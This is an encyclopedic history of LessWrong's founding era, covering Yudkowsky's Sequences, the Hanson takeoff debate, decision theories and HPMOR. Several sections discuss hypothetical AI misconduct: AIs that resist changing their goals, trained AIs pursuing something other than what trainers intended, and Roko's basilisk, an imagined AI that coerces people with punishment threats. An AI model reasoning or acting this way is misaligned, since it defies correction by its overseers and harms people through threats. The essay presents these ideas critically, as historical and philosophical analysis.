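# LessWrong's founding era, 2009–2013: Yudkowsky's community blog and AI risk

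## The Sequences and the founding of LessWrong, to April 2009

LessWrong is a public blog and forum about reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, opened it in February 2009 and added several hundred of his own essays, most of which readers know as the Sequences. Over the next four years the site became a meeting place for people who thought that advanced AI might end human civilisation. Its official subject, however, was the "art of human rationality", and Yudkowsky banned discussion of advanced AI for the first two months. He had already spent years arguing directly that advanced AI was dangerous, and had persuaded very few people.

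### From SL4 to Overcoming Bias

In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. It worked on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which in this period meant a machine at least as capable as humans across all relevant tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves might quickly far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; Yudkowsky's circle often called it the Singularity. If it happened, a great deal would depend on the goals of the first such machine. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to design a benevolent one, and "Friendly AI" became his term for an advanced AI whose goals are compatible with what humans value.

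Yudkowsky was slow to take the Friendly AI problem seriously. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from the Sequences, he wrote that he had noticed the problem in 2001 but still wanted to press on towards the Singularity, because he did not feel in his gut that nature was allowed to kill him.

The early arguments took place on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky set up to discuss superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the far end of a scale of how startling ideas about the future are. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to February 2000. Yudkowsky grew frustrated with the list. According to LessWrong's own history, he failed to teach its members Bayes' theorem and went off to do AI research himself. When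 that stalled too, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research needed.

Yudkowsky gave the mathematician John Baez a similar account in a 2011 interview, but put more emphasis on winning supporters. He said that after a few years of "beating my head against the wall", he realised he had to start over and explain the basics. He argued that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for sick kittens unless the audience knew about scope insensitivity (concern barely rises with the number of victims), the affect heuristic (people judge a thing by how it makes them feel) and marginal expected utility (how much good one more unit of effort will probably do). He added that the Singularity Institute had grown faster since he began on the basics, though he had also been blogging daily to a large audience, and the publicity alone could account for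 much of the growth.

He did that blogging on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from that month, lists Hanson, Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom among the people behind the blog. It describes the blog as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed. A few dozen people wrote for it. According to its *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

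### Belief and evidence

Yudkowsky's first essay there compared rationality to a martial art because people can train in it. LessWrong's *Article summaries* opens with this comparison. Much of the training concerned the purpose of beliefs. People should be able to use their beliefs to work out what to expect. If two people disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, but both expect a microphone left in the forest to make the same recording, they are disagreeing about the meaning of the word "sound".

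Evidence then has an exact meaning. An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Yudkowsky's standard example was a cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women who come for screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of the cancers, and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of the healthy women. For a woman who tests positive,

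$$P(\text{cancer}\mid +)=\frac{0.01\times 0.80}{0.01\times 0.80+0.99\times 0.096}=\frac{0.008}{0.103}\approx 7.8\%.$$

Most people guess far higher because they look at the 80% and forget how many healthy women there are. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it.

The same numbers illustrate a second rule that Yudkowsky relied on heavily. A negative result lowers the probability of cancer to about 0.2%. The average of the probabilities after a positive and a negative result, weighted by how often each result occurs (10.3% and 89.7% of the time), is 1%, the same as before the test. So if seeing something would raise a person's confidence, failing to see it has to lower it. Yudkowsky's example of someone breaking this rule was Earl Warren. In 1942, as California's attorney general, Warren argued that the absence of sabotage by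 Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, even though sabotage would also have counted against them.

Other essays applied the same discipline to choices. In the Allais paradox, which LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries* lists under inconsistent decisions, most people prefer a certain \$24,000 to a 33/34 chance of \$27,000. Most of them also prefer a 33% chance of \$27,000 to a 34% chance of \$24,000. But the second pair is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play, so no consistent way of valuing the money fits both answers. Psychologists and probability theorists had already published nearly all of this material. Yudkowsky turned it into a single long course, in plain and often funny prose, that ended in conclusions most of his sources had never drawn.

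### The case of many worlds

The boldest of those conclusions outside AI concerned physics. Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wave spread over many possibilities, and the Schrödinger equation describes how the wave changes over time. Yet an experimenter who measures the particle sees only one outcome. The traditional account adds a second rule, that measurement makes the wave "collapse" to a single result. The many-worlds interpretation drops this rule, so every outcome happens, each in its own branch with its own copy of the experimenter.

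In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is clearly better than theories in which the wave function collapses. He objected that collapse would be the only fundamental law that is random and acts instantly across any distance, and that the Schrödinger equation already predicts what each experimenter will see without it. He held that a theory's simplicity depends on how many laws it needs, so extra worlds that follow from the existing laws don't make it less simple. He also argued that while scientists wait for an experiment to separate two theories, a good Bayesian starts with higher odds on the simpler one and so should already have chosen between them.

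The objection is that he treated an open question as settled. Physicists and philosophers of physics still disagree about it, and some rival theories alter the equation in ways that experiments can test. Yudkowsky acknowledged that many worlds also has a gap. It doesn't explain why, if every outcome happens, experimenters see some outcomes more often than others, in the proportions that quantum mechanics predicts. After the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted a video conversation with him (Aaronson, in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*), the first commenter said that Yudkowsky seemed very confident about things nobody had ever seen, "be it strong AI or other worlds".

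In a 2012 survey of LessWrong's readers, those who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation gave many worlds a 54.3% chance on average, and the others gave it 51.3%. A gap that size would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Both groups were much less sure than Yudkowsky. Readers who had been in the community longer tended to believe in many worlds more. This is what one would expect if readers were persuaded by the essays rather than by their knowledge of physics, although being able to solve the equation is a poor measure of expertise in what it means.

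### Why an AI would not share human values

Yudkowsky developed his argument about AI in several steps across the Sequences, beginning with whether a machine could exceed human intelligence. He told Baez that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would break no law of physics. Such a mind would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds. He also saw no reason to think that evolution, working by small changes from an ape, hit on the best possible design at its first attempt.

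Yudkowsky also described a vast space of possible minds in which all of humanity fits into one tiny dot. An AI could lie anywhere in that space, yet people ask what "AIs" will do as though they were a foreign tribe with its own customs. He liked to point to the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where a monstrous insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed without noticing that the monster would share a man's tastes. Most of the space contains nothing like human kindness. A powerful AI that was indifferent to people would still have other uses for the matter and energy they live on.

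Yudkowsky used Gandhi as an example to argue that an AI would not adopt better goals as it grew wiser. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die and can see what the pill would lead to. By the same reasoning, an AI that judges every action by its present goals, including rewriting itself, will keep those goals. Yudkowsky called the argument informal and admitted to Baez that he could not yet prove it for an agent that rewrites its own reasoning.

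In his metaethics essays, from the summer of 2008, Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it. He argued that no argument moves every possible mind. He used "right" to mean the large and tangled set of things that humans care about on reflection. He imagined a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turn out to be heaps with a prime number of pebbles. A clever AI could work out the rule and predict which heaps the species would praise, but this would give it no reason to build any. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts that any good enough reasoner could find, will reject part of this. But to conclude that a sufficiently intelligent AI would do what is right, the realist must also claim that any mind that finds these facts must care about them, which is harder to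 defend.

The last step is "Value is Fragile", from January 2009, which considers what happens if the designers get nearly everything right but leave out one thing, such as boredom. Human boredom is selective. People don't tire of breathing, but they do tire of replaying the same video game level, even if the colours of the pixels change. An ordinary maximising agent lacks this kind of boredom, so it would repeat the best experience it could find, occasionally trying something else in case that scored higher. It could fill the future with happy minds reliving one excellent moment. LessWrong's summary of the essay concludes that a future that does not inherit human values in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth".

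That very strong claim depends on the AI being a maximiser. An agent that pursued its goals only moderately, or let people correct it, could lack one human value without eliminating the others from the future.

In the Fun Theory essays, which came out around the same time, Yudkowsky asked what a good future would contain. He argued that pleasure on demand would not be enough, because people grow used to any fixed improvement. He also rejected an eternity of games without consequences. He thought people have a real interest in running their own lives, so a world with better rules that its inhabitants could understand and use might be preferable to one with a benevolent machine to pray to. He expected a better future to frighten a visitor from the present in some respects, as the present would frighten a visitor from the past. The essays made human values look much more complicated than happiness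 or the satisfaction of wishes, which made the AI designer's task look harder too.

Language models have since raised doubts about this part of the argument. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that the Singularity Institute's writers had expected it to be very hard to get a detailed account of human values into a machine. Yet GPT-4, trained mostly on human text, judged everyday moral questions about as well as an ordinary person, and could also describe boredom. The usual reply is that the writers never doubted that a smart AI would know what people value, and that the difficulty is getting it to pursue those values. The pebble-sorters' AI, for example, knows its makers' values perfectly.

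Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers grow modern AIs rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses the drives that produce the behaviour. Evolution "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food, and humans then invented sweeteners with no calories. A superhuman AI, they say, might likewise understand exactly what its trainers wanted but pursue something that only resembled it during training. Critics answer that developers, unlike evolution, can watch for the wrong drives and train against them. Barnett's point seems to me to resolve the worry that nobody could ever convey human values in enough detail, but it barely changes the argument about motives.

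### The debate with Hanson

Hanson accepted that machines would one day surpass people. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast, and above all how *locally*, this would happen, and they debated it on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as a book.

Yudkowsky thought that a single project might go from an unremarkable AI to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. An AI that improves its own design also gets better at making further improvements. This loop has no real precedent, because human inventors have never been able to redesign their own brains. He pointed to the step from chimpanzee to human, where modest changes to the brain produced an enormous difference in power.

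Hanson answered from economic history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no small group kept the gains to itself, because useful innovations come in many small pieces from many places and spread to others. He expected the first machines with human-level ability would probably be computer copies of human brains. The economy might then double in weeks, with many parties sharing in the growth. He also thought an AI would need a vast stock of knowledge more than a clever architecture, so he praised Cyc, a long-running project to enter common sense into a computer by hand.

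If Yudkowsky was right, the goals of one machine would determine the future, and somebody had to solve Friendly AI before anyone built that machine. On Hanson's view, law, trade and competition would have time to help shape the outcome. Parts of both positions have since held up poorly. The strongest systems have come from several large companies competing with enormous computing budgets, and they rely on knowledge drawn from human writing, which fits Hanson's account better. But neither brain copies nor Cyc reached this level first, and Yudkowsky's central question, how far AI can speed up AI research, is still in dispute.

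### The launch and the ban on AI

As the debate began, Yudkowsky asked readers in *Whither OB* what should become of Overcoming Bias, which then drew more than a quarter of a million page views a month. Both he and Hanson planned to write less. They could recruit enough good authors to keep up a post a day, turn the blog over to its community, or close it and leave the archive online. Yudkowsky wanted to try "an online rationalist community". Many readers doubted such a community would work. Several pointed to Digg and Reddit, where they thought voting rewarded whatever the crowd already believed.

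He went ahead with voting anyway. On 27 January 2009 he announced a sister site, tentatively called "Less Wrong", built on Reddit's open-source code. Anyone could write for it, readers would vote posts up or down, and the editors would promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page. By 26 February, when a test version opened for comments, Yudkowsky, Hanson and "Nick" (almost certainly Bostrom) had decided instead to keep the two sites separate, with links to each other in the sidebar. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

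Posting opened on 5 March to anyone whose comments had earned 20 points of "karma", the running total of other users' votes, as Yudkowsky announced in *Posting now enabled* (2009). A bug gave users a free point for each comment they wrote, and a user with 19 points wrote one to test whether it would bring him to 20. Another regular, Kaj Sotala, admitted voting for a comment he found unremarkable because other people already had. Hanson, an administrator who could also let people post, wrote two of the first articles that Yudkowsky recommended in *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*. In one of them, he asked how people could test whether they were more rational than others.

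Two institutions backed the new site, FHI and the Singularity Institute. In November 2008 both had offered to pay for software if the site needed it. The Singularity Institute also employed Yudkowsky, so it supported the writing itself. A later version of *About Less Wrong*, which Yudkowsky first posted in 2009, describes the site as "brought to you by" FHI but warns that neither the institute nor Oxford necessarily endorses anything on it. A company called Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site. *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011), a blog post, records that by 2011 LessWrong's introduction for newcomers named both institutes as associates. None of these notices gives a sum, and it is unclear whether either institute ever had to pay for software.

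On 9 February, before the site opened, Yudkowsky had announced in *And Say No More Of It* that nobody was to discuss the Singularity or AGI on LessWrong until the end of April. Overcoming Bias had spent months on the Singularity, and he wanted the new community to form around rationality first. He had just acknowledged that he taught rationality partly for the sake of his larger cause, and he now argued that anyone with an ulterior motive must still serve the stated purpose wholeheartedly. One reader objected that nobody can fully optimise for two things at once. Another, who had come two months earlier for the AI posts, begged him to bring them back.

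The ban held well enough that users joked about it, referring to "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and, according to LessWrong's wiki, "The Institute that Must Not be Named". It was also awkward to apply. Anna Salamon, one of the site's first authors, raised the idea of a separate site for AI. Someone else asked whether the ban covered Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a nearly infallible being has already predicted the choice.

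## Decision theory and Roko's basilisk, 2009–2010

The user who asked whether the ban on AI covered Newcomb's problem had found a hard case, since the problem belongs to philosophy but Yudkowsky studied it because of AI. Decision theory tries to state exactly which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. People get by without an exact answer, but the designers of an AI may have to write one down, and an AI that can edit its own code may replace what they wrote. According to LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, an AI has an incentive to rewrite itself if its later choices conflict with what it would have wanted earlier, and rewriting is risky. Programs also face situations that people rarely do, because someone can copy a program, run it in advance to see what it will do, or show its code to another program.

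### Newcomb's problem

A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega has already filled the boxes and left.

Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the results one should expect on learning that one has done it:

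$$\text{one box: } 0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist counts only what the act causes, and the act cannot change what is already in the box. If the player thinks the million is there with probability *q*, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is \$1,000 better whatever *q* is.

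Yudkowsky rejected the causal answer because the people who follow it leave with \$1,000 while the others leave with a million. But he thought evidential theory did even worse in the "smoking lesion" problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. An evidential decision theorist who would enjoy smoking still abstains, because starting would be a sign of having the lesion. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking.

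In the 2012 survey of LessWrong's readers, 61.4% said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem and 6.6% said they would take both. The rest were unsure, didn't understand the question or skipped it. Philosophers leaned the other way in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, with 39% favouring two boxes and 31% one. Many of LessWrong's readers had learned the problem from Yudkowsky, so their agreement with him is weak evidence that he was right.

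### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a game in which Omega, known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the player for \$100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid the player \$10,000, but only if it had predicted that the player would hand over the \$100 on tails. The player learns of the game only after the toss. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 19 March 2009, during LessWrong's ban on discussing AI.

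Before the toss, a player who is disposed to pay can expect

$$0.5\times 10{,}000 - 0.5\times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and one who is disposed to refuse can expect nothing. So it is better to be someone who pays. But the player already knows that the coin came up tails. Updating on that fact, as Bayes' theorem requires, takes the probability of heads to zero, and the \$10,000 disappears from the calculation. All that remains is a choice between losing \$100 and losing nothing. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore both refuse, although both would have agreed beforehand to pay.

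One commenter answered with "No-mega", who gives \$10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. If a player expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, being disposed to pay is better only when 4,950(1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000*p*, so *p* must be below about 33%. The best disposition therefore depends on which predictors the player expects to meet. Nesov replied that the commitment covers exactly the situation he described, in which Omega has turned up.

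Another commenter proposed a version without luck, in which Omega asks for \$100 however the coin lands, then gives \$10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who would pay either way always gain \$9,900, while those who refuse get nothing. This is a better argument for paying than Nesov's original, because being disposed to pay either way never leaves anyone worse off.

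### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky had been hinting at an unpublished "timeless decision theory", or TDT. The cryptographer Wei Dai had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, and in August 2009 posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Within a week, Yudkowsky summarized TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009).

A TDT agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Yudkowsky compared this to two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the other shows, even though no signal has passed between them, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction and the player's choice similarly depend on the same reasoning, so a TDT agent takes one box. In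 the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't run the agent's decision procedure, so the agent smokes.

TDT also differs from causal decision theory in the prisoner's dilemma. Say two players get \$10 each if both cooperate and \$1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets \$15 and the other player nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But a player who faces an exact copy of itself can only end up with \$10 or \$1, because the copy will make the same move. A causal decision theorist still defects and gets \$1, while a TDT agent cooperates and gets \$10.

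Dai's theory became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. He asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to their own source code, and to ask what would follow from each possible output. His first version chose the best output for the input it had received. In February 2010 he found a flaw. Suppose Omega copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and rewards them only if they choose different letters, A or B. Copies that each work out their own best answer have no way to coordinate. The corrected version picks a whole policy *f*, a table giving an output for every possible input, before looking at any input. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*,

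$$f^{*}=\arg\max_{f}\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values it, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows *f*. The agent then looks up its actual input in the highest-scoring table. The table "If labelled 1, choose A; if labelled 2, choose B" wins the copying game.

TDT and UDT differ on counterfactual mugging. A UDT agent compares the expected values of two policies over both outcomes of the coin toss, \$4,950 for paying and \$0 for refusing, so it pays. A TDT agent first updates on what it knows, including that the coin came up tails. Paying is then worth −\$100 and refusing \$0, so it refuses. Commenters at the time interpreted TDT this way, though the LessWrong wiki article *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined. Yudkowsky conceded that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem he had left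 open.

Neither theory was finished. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that could assign probabilities to the results of computations the agent had not carried out, and nobody knew how to build one. TDT also had a counterexample in the prisoner's dilemma. A player submits an AI to a contest against TDT agents, each of which has an even chance of meeting another TDT agent or the submission. Mutual cooperation earns 5 points, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 6. If the player submits a causal decision theorist, the TDT agents still cooperate, since that earns them 2.5 on average against 1 for defecting. The submission defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT submission would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems where the payoff depends on what an agent decides, and that these opponents also respond to *how* it decides. That is a fair description of TDT's limits,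 but an AI dealing with other AIs that can read its code would often face problems TDT was not designed for.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

*Functional Decision Theory*, a 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presented a successor theory to academic readers. An agent that follows the theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box even when both boxes are transparent and it can see the million.

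The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defended taking both boxes. With transparent boxes, the extra \$1,000 is guaranteed. Most people who take it end up poorer, but in his view this doesn't make taking it irrational. He objected in the same way to the theory's advice on blackmail. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because a good predictor would rarely blackmail someone who would refuse. Schwarz answered that this doesn't help someone who is already being blackmailed.

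William MacAskill objected to the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case in which an agent must take either a left box that visibly contains a bomb or a right box that costs \$100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. The theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death. Its defenders reply that agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, and so nearly always save \$100. MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function, as the theory requires. Its supporters have not agreed on an answer to this, or on what would happen if a function gave an output that it mathematically cannot give.

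The dispute over bombs and blackmail is largely about whether a theory of rationality should judge an act in someone's current situation or a policy across all the situations where it might apply. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later forum post, suggests keeping ordinary decision theory and adding a separate reason to cooperate with one's past self. The policy view is attractive for AI because programmers choose a design before the coin is tossed, but it doesn't follow that a person who has already seen tails should pay.

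### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a prolific LessWrong author called Roko turned these ideas against Yudkowsky's plan for a Friendly AI. Under the plan, known as coherent extrapolated volition or CEV, the AI would work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that. Roko argued that such an AI might punish people who had not done enough to create it. From the passage preserved in LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* and the account in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the argument runs as follows:

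1. An intelligence explosion produces one dominant AI that follows CEV.
2. About 150,000 people die every day without it, so it would prefer that people in its past had given more money to reduce the risk of human extinction.
3. It reasons like a TDT or UDT agent, so it may adopt a policy of punishment because people who foresee the policy will give more.
4. Some people alive today can foresee it well enough, and will give in.
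5. The AI will make a few people suffer if that helps many more.

It might therefore punish anyone who knew about the risk but gave less than all their disposable income. People who had never thought about the risk would be safe, because the threat could not have influenced them. Reading the argument would put a person in danger, so it was later named the "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

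Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI. A commenter said that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates instead of donations, and Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He also suggested that worried donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate any winnings, since on the many-worlds view some copy of them would win.

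The argument fails at several points. Once the AI exists, the donations have either arrived or not, and punishing people would waste resources. A UDT agent could still punish if doing so were part of the best policy. But suppose the policy lowers the AI's utility by *c* on average, a donation raises it by *g*, and the AI's real willingness to punish raises the chance of a donation by Δ. The policy is worthwhile only if Δ*g* is greater than *c*. Nobody in 2010 could inspect the code of an AI that did not exist, so people's fears would have been the same whether or not it would ever carry out the threat, which makes Δ zero. A blackmailer would therefore do best to let people believe the threat without carrying it out. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way.

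People can also refuse to respond to threats. If no threat will make someone donate, there is no point in making one. Yudkowsky later gave a numerical example in which two players must agree on how to divide \$10 or both get nothing. If one demands \$6, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than \$5 on average, so it gains nothing over an even split. But nobody has proved which threats a TDT or UDT agent would resist, so this reply is less secure than the point about knowledge.

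Finally, other possible AIs would make opposite demands. One might punish exactly the people who had helped the first. Critics make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he rewards believers and punishes the rest. They point out that a different god might punish belief. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky raised the objection about other AIs in the original discussion, and Roko accepted it in 2020.

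### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in a furious comment, much of it in capitals, and deleted the post and its discussion within hours. He banned the topic, and the ban lasted until October 2015. Roko removed his other posts and left. In December 2010 a user called waitingforgodel, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, described a protest against the deletions. For each deletion, he would email or telephone American conservatives in support of a law he thought would make an unfriendly AI slightly more likely, but Yudkowsky did not give way.

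Yudkowsky later said he had never believed that an AI following CEV would torture people who had heard of Roko's idea. He feared that some unknown variant might work, and saw no benefit in exposing anyone to it. His 2010 comment partly supports this account. He doubted that anyone, including himself, knew enough detail to be in danger, and he told readers to ignore all such blackmail. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He never plainly said that Roko's own scenario was wrong, so readers could easily conclude that he believed it. He has since called the deletion a huge mistake.

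The ban made the story famous, removed the comments that refuted Roko, and kept LessWrong's users from explaining what they thought. RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience, described their views instead. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote there that the rationalists "really do believe that". A 2021 copy of the site's later article on the basilisk is more careful. It acknowledges that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the argument, but says they advocated almost all of its premises. It also objects that the argument relies on many doubtful assumptions, including that an AI could reconstruct dead people and that people should fear for a simulated copy as they would for themselves.

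LessWrong's own article, published when the ban ended, replies that most users rejected the argument from the start and that critics' only evidence that users believed it was the moderation. It adds that RationalWiki's editors had mistaken an attack on Yudkowsky's programme for an advertisement for it. The criticism of the premises is partly fair, since Roko built on ideas popular on the site. But the argument also depends on people predicting the AI and giving in to it, and Yudkowsky had rejected both in his first comment.

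In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It reached a much larger audience in 2018 through articles about a joke that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had in common, including The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

### Reports of distressed readers

Accounts of the harm became more severe as they spread. In his post, Roko mentioned one unnamed person at the Singularity Institute who had suffered "terrible nightmares". In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky referred to "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", without saying how many or how badly they were affected. In 2012 the *New York Observer* reported a rumour that one reader had had a nervous breakdown. By 2014 *Slate* was attributing to Yudkowsky the claim that Roko had brought several users to the point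 of breakdown. A later blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, repeats this claim. Neither Roko's post nor the deletion notice mentions a breakdown.

But some of the distress was real. Roko wrote in December 2010 that he wished he had never come across these ideas. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because frightened LessWrong readers had emailed them for help. In a 2016 survey of the wider community, 142 of 1,606 people (8.8%) said the basilisk had made them anxious. Another 189 (11.8%) said it had, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, so we can't tell from these figures how common the anxiety was, and the survey did not measure its severity. The blogger Ziz LaSota, whom *The New York Times* quoted in 2025, had come to fear that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save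 the world, which is almost the reverse of Roko's threat.

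## Who joined and what they built, 2010–2013

At the end of February 2010, Yudkowsky began publishing a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), on a fan-fiction site under the pen name "Less Wrong". It soon brought LessWrong more new readers than any other source. By then readers had begun to meet in person, and within three years some of them were running workshops and giving money to charity together.

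### Yudkowsky's fiction

In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the school of magic having read a lot of science. Early on, he and Draco Malfoy, a boy from a family of wizard supremacists, investigate why wizards seem weaker than their ancestors. Draco thinks wizards have diluted their magic by marrying outsiders. Harry makes him consider other explanations and work out what each one predicts.

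If magical strength came from many inherited parts, mixing with non-wizards could weaken it. But if a single gene makes someone a wizard, and a child needs two copies, then "Squibs", the non-magical children of wizard families, would have one copy each. Each Squib parent would pass it on half the time, so about ½ × ½ = ¼ of two Squibs' children should be wizards. The family records that Draco has collected show about a quarter. He realises that, because of his own evidence, he can no longer believe what his father taught him, and he casts a torture spell on Harry. The Sequences had also told readers to work out what their beliefs predict, but here a character suffers for doing so.

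Some readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* found the dialogue stilted and complained that intelligence matters more than any other quality in the story. Harry, for example, dismisses Ron, his best friend in the original books, as useless.

Yudkowsky had already used fiction to argue about values. In "Three Worlds Collide", a novella from early 2009, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as the essence of goodness. The Superhappies have abolished pain and are appalled by both of the others. All three species understand each other well enough, but they want different things. The Superhappies, who are the most powerful, propose that all three change. Humans would lose the capacity to suffer and, in fairness to the Babyeaters, would start eating infants that were not yet conscious. In one ending the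 humans submit. In the other they blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity, killing everyone nearby who can't leave in time. Of 102 LessWrong readers who gave a preference in a 2009 survey, 68 chose to blow up the star.

### HPMOR as a recruiting tool

404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* describes the 660,000-word novel, which Yudkowsky finished in 2015, as an explicit recruiting tool. The novel also raised money. Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* quotes Yudkowsky's reply to a reader who wanted to give \$10,000 to the Singularity Institute. He asked for the donor's name so he could work out how close donations were to the threshold for updating the story every four days. Some fans compared the arrangement to a cult.

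The best figures on recruitment come from surveys of LessWrong readers run by Scott Alexander, then a medical student who wrote on the site as "Yvain". In *2011 Survey Results* he reported that 196 of 1,090 respondents (18%) had come to the site through HPMOR. The figure was 262 of 1,195 (22%) in 2012 and 400 of 1,636 (24%) in 2013. Excluding respondents who had been there since Overcoming Bias, and so could not have come through the novel, the shares rise to 25%, 28% and 30%.

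HPMOR referred 262 of the respondents to the 2012 survey. About half of all respondents had never written anything on the site. Only 39 worked in AI, whether on safety or anything else, so at least 223 of the people HPMOR referred did not. Many respondents were students, however, so the survey was too early to show what they would do for a living.

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander wrote that he still meets MIT students working on AI safety who credit their advisers in public but admit in private that "it was the fanfic". He had once gently told Yudkowsky that the novel might be a poor use of time, and now thought he could hardly have been more wrong. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, told students at his old college that he would have advised his younger self to read HPMOR. He also thinks it may be the best way to make someone want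 to read the Sequences, which can seem opaque at first.

HPMOR has very little to do with AI, but it led Sonia Joseph, whom Ellen Huet interviewed for *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, to Yudkowsky's arguments about the subject. Joseph first read it at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She then looked for his other writing and found those arguments there.

Hostile writers also take the novel's influence seriously. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) gives it a section headed "The gospel according to Harry Potter". *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) traces the intellectual origins of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the wider movement, a much larger claim than that some of their staff liked the novel. Its readers went in very different directions. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* names two whom HPMOR inspired: Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the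 centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and Ziz LaSota.

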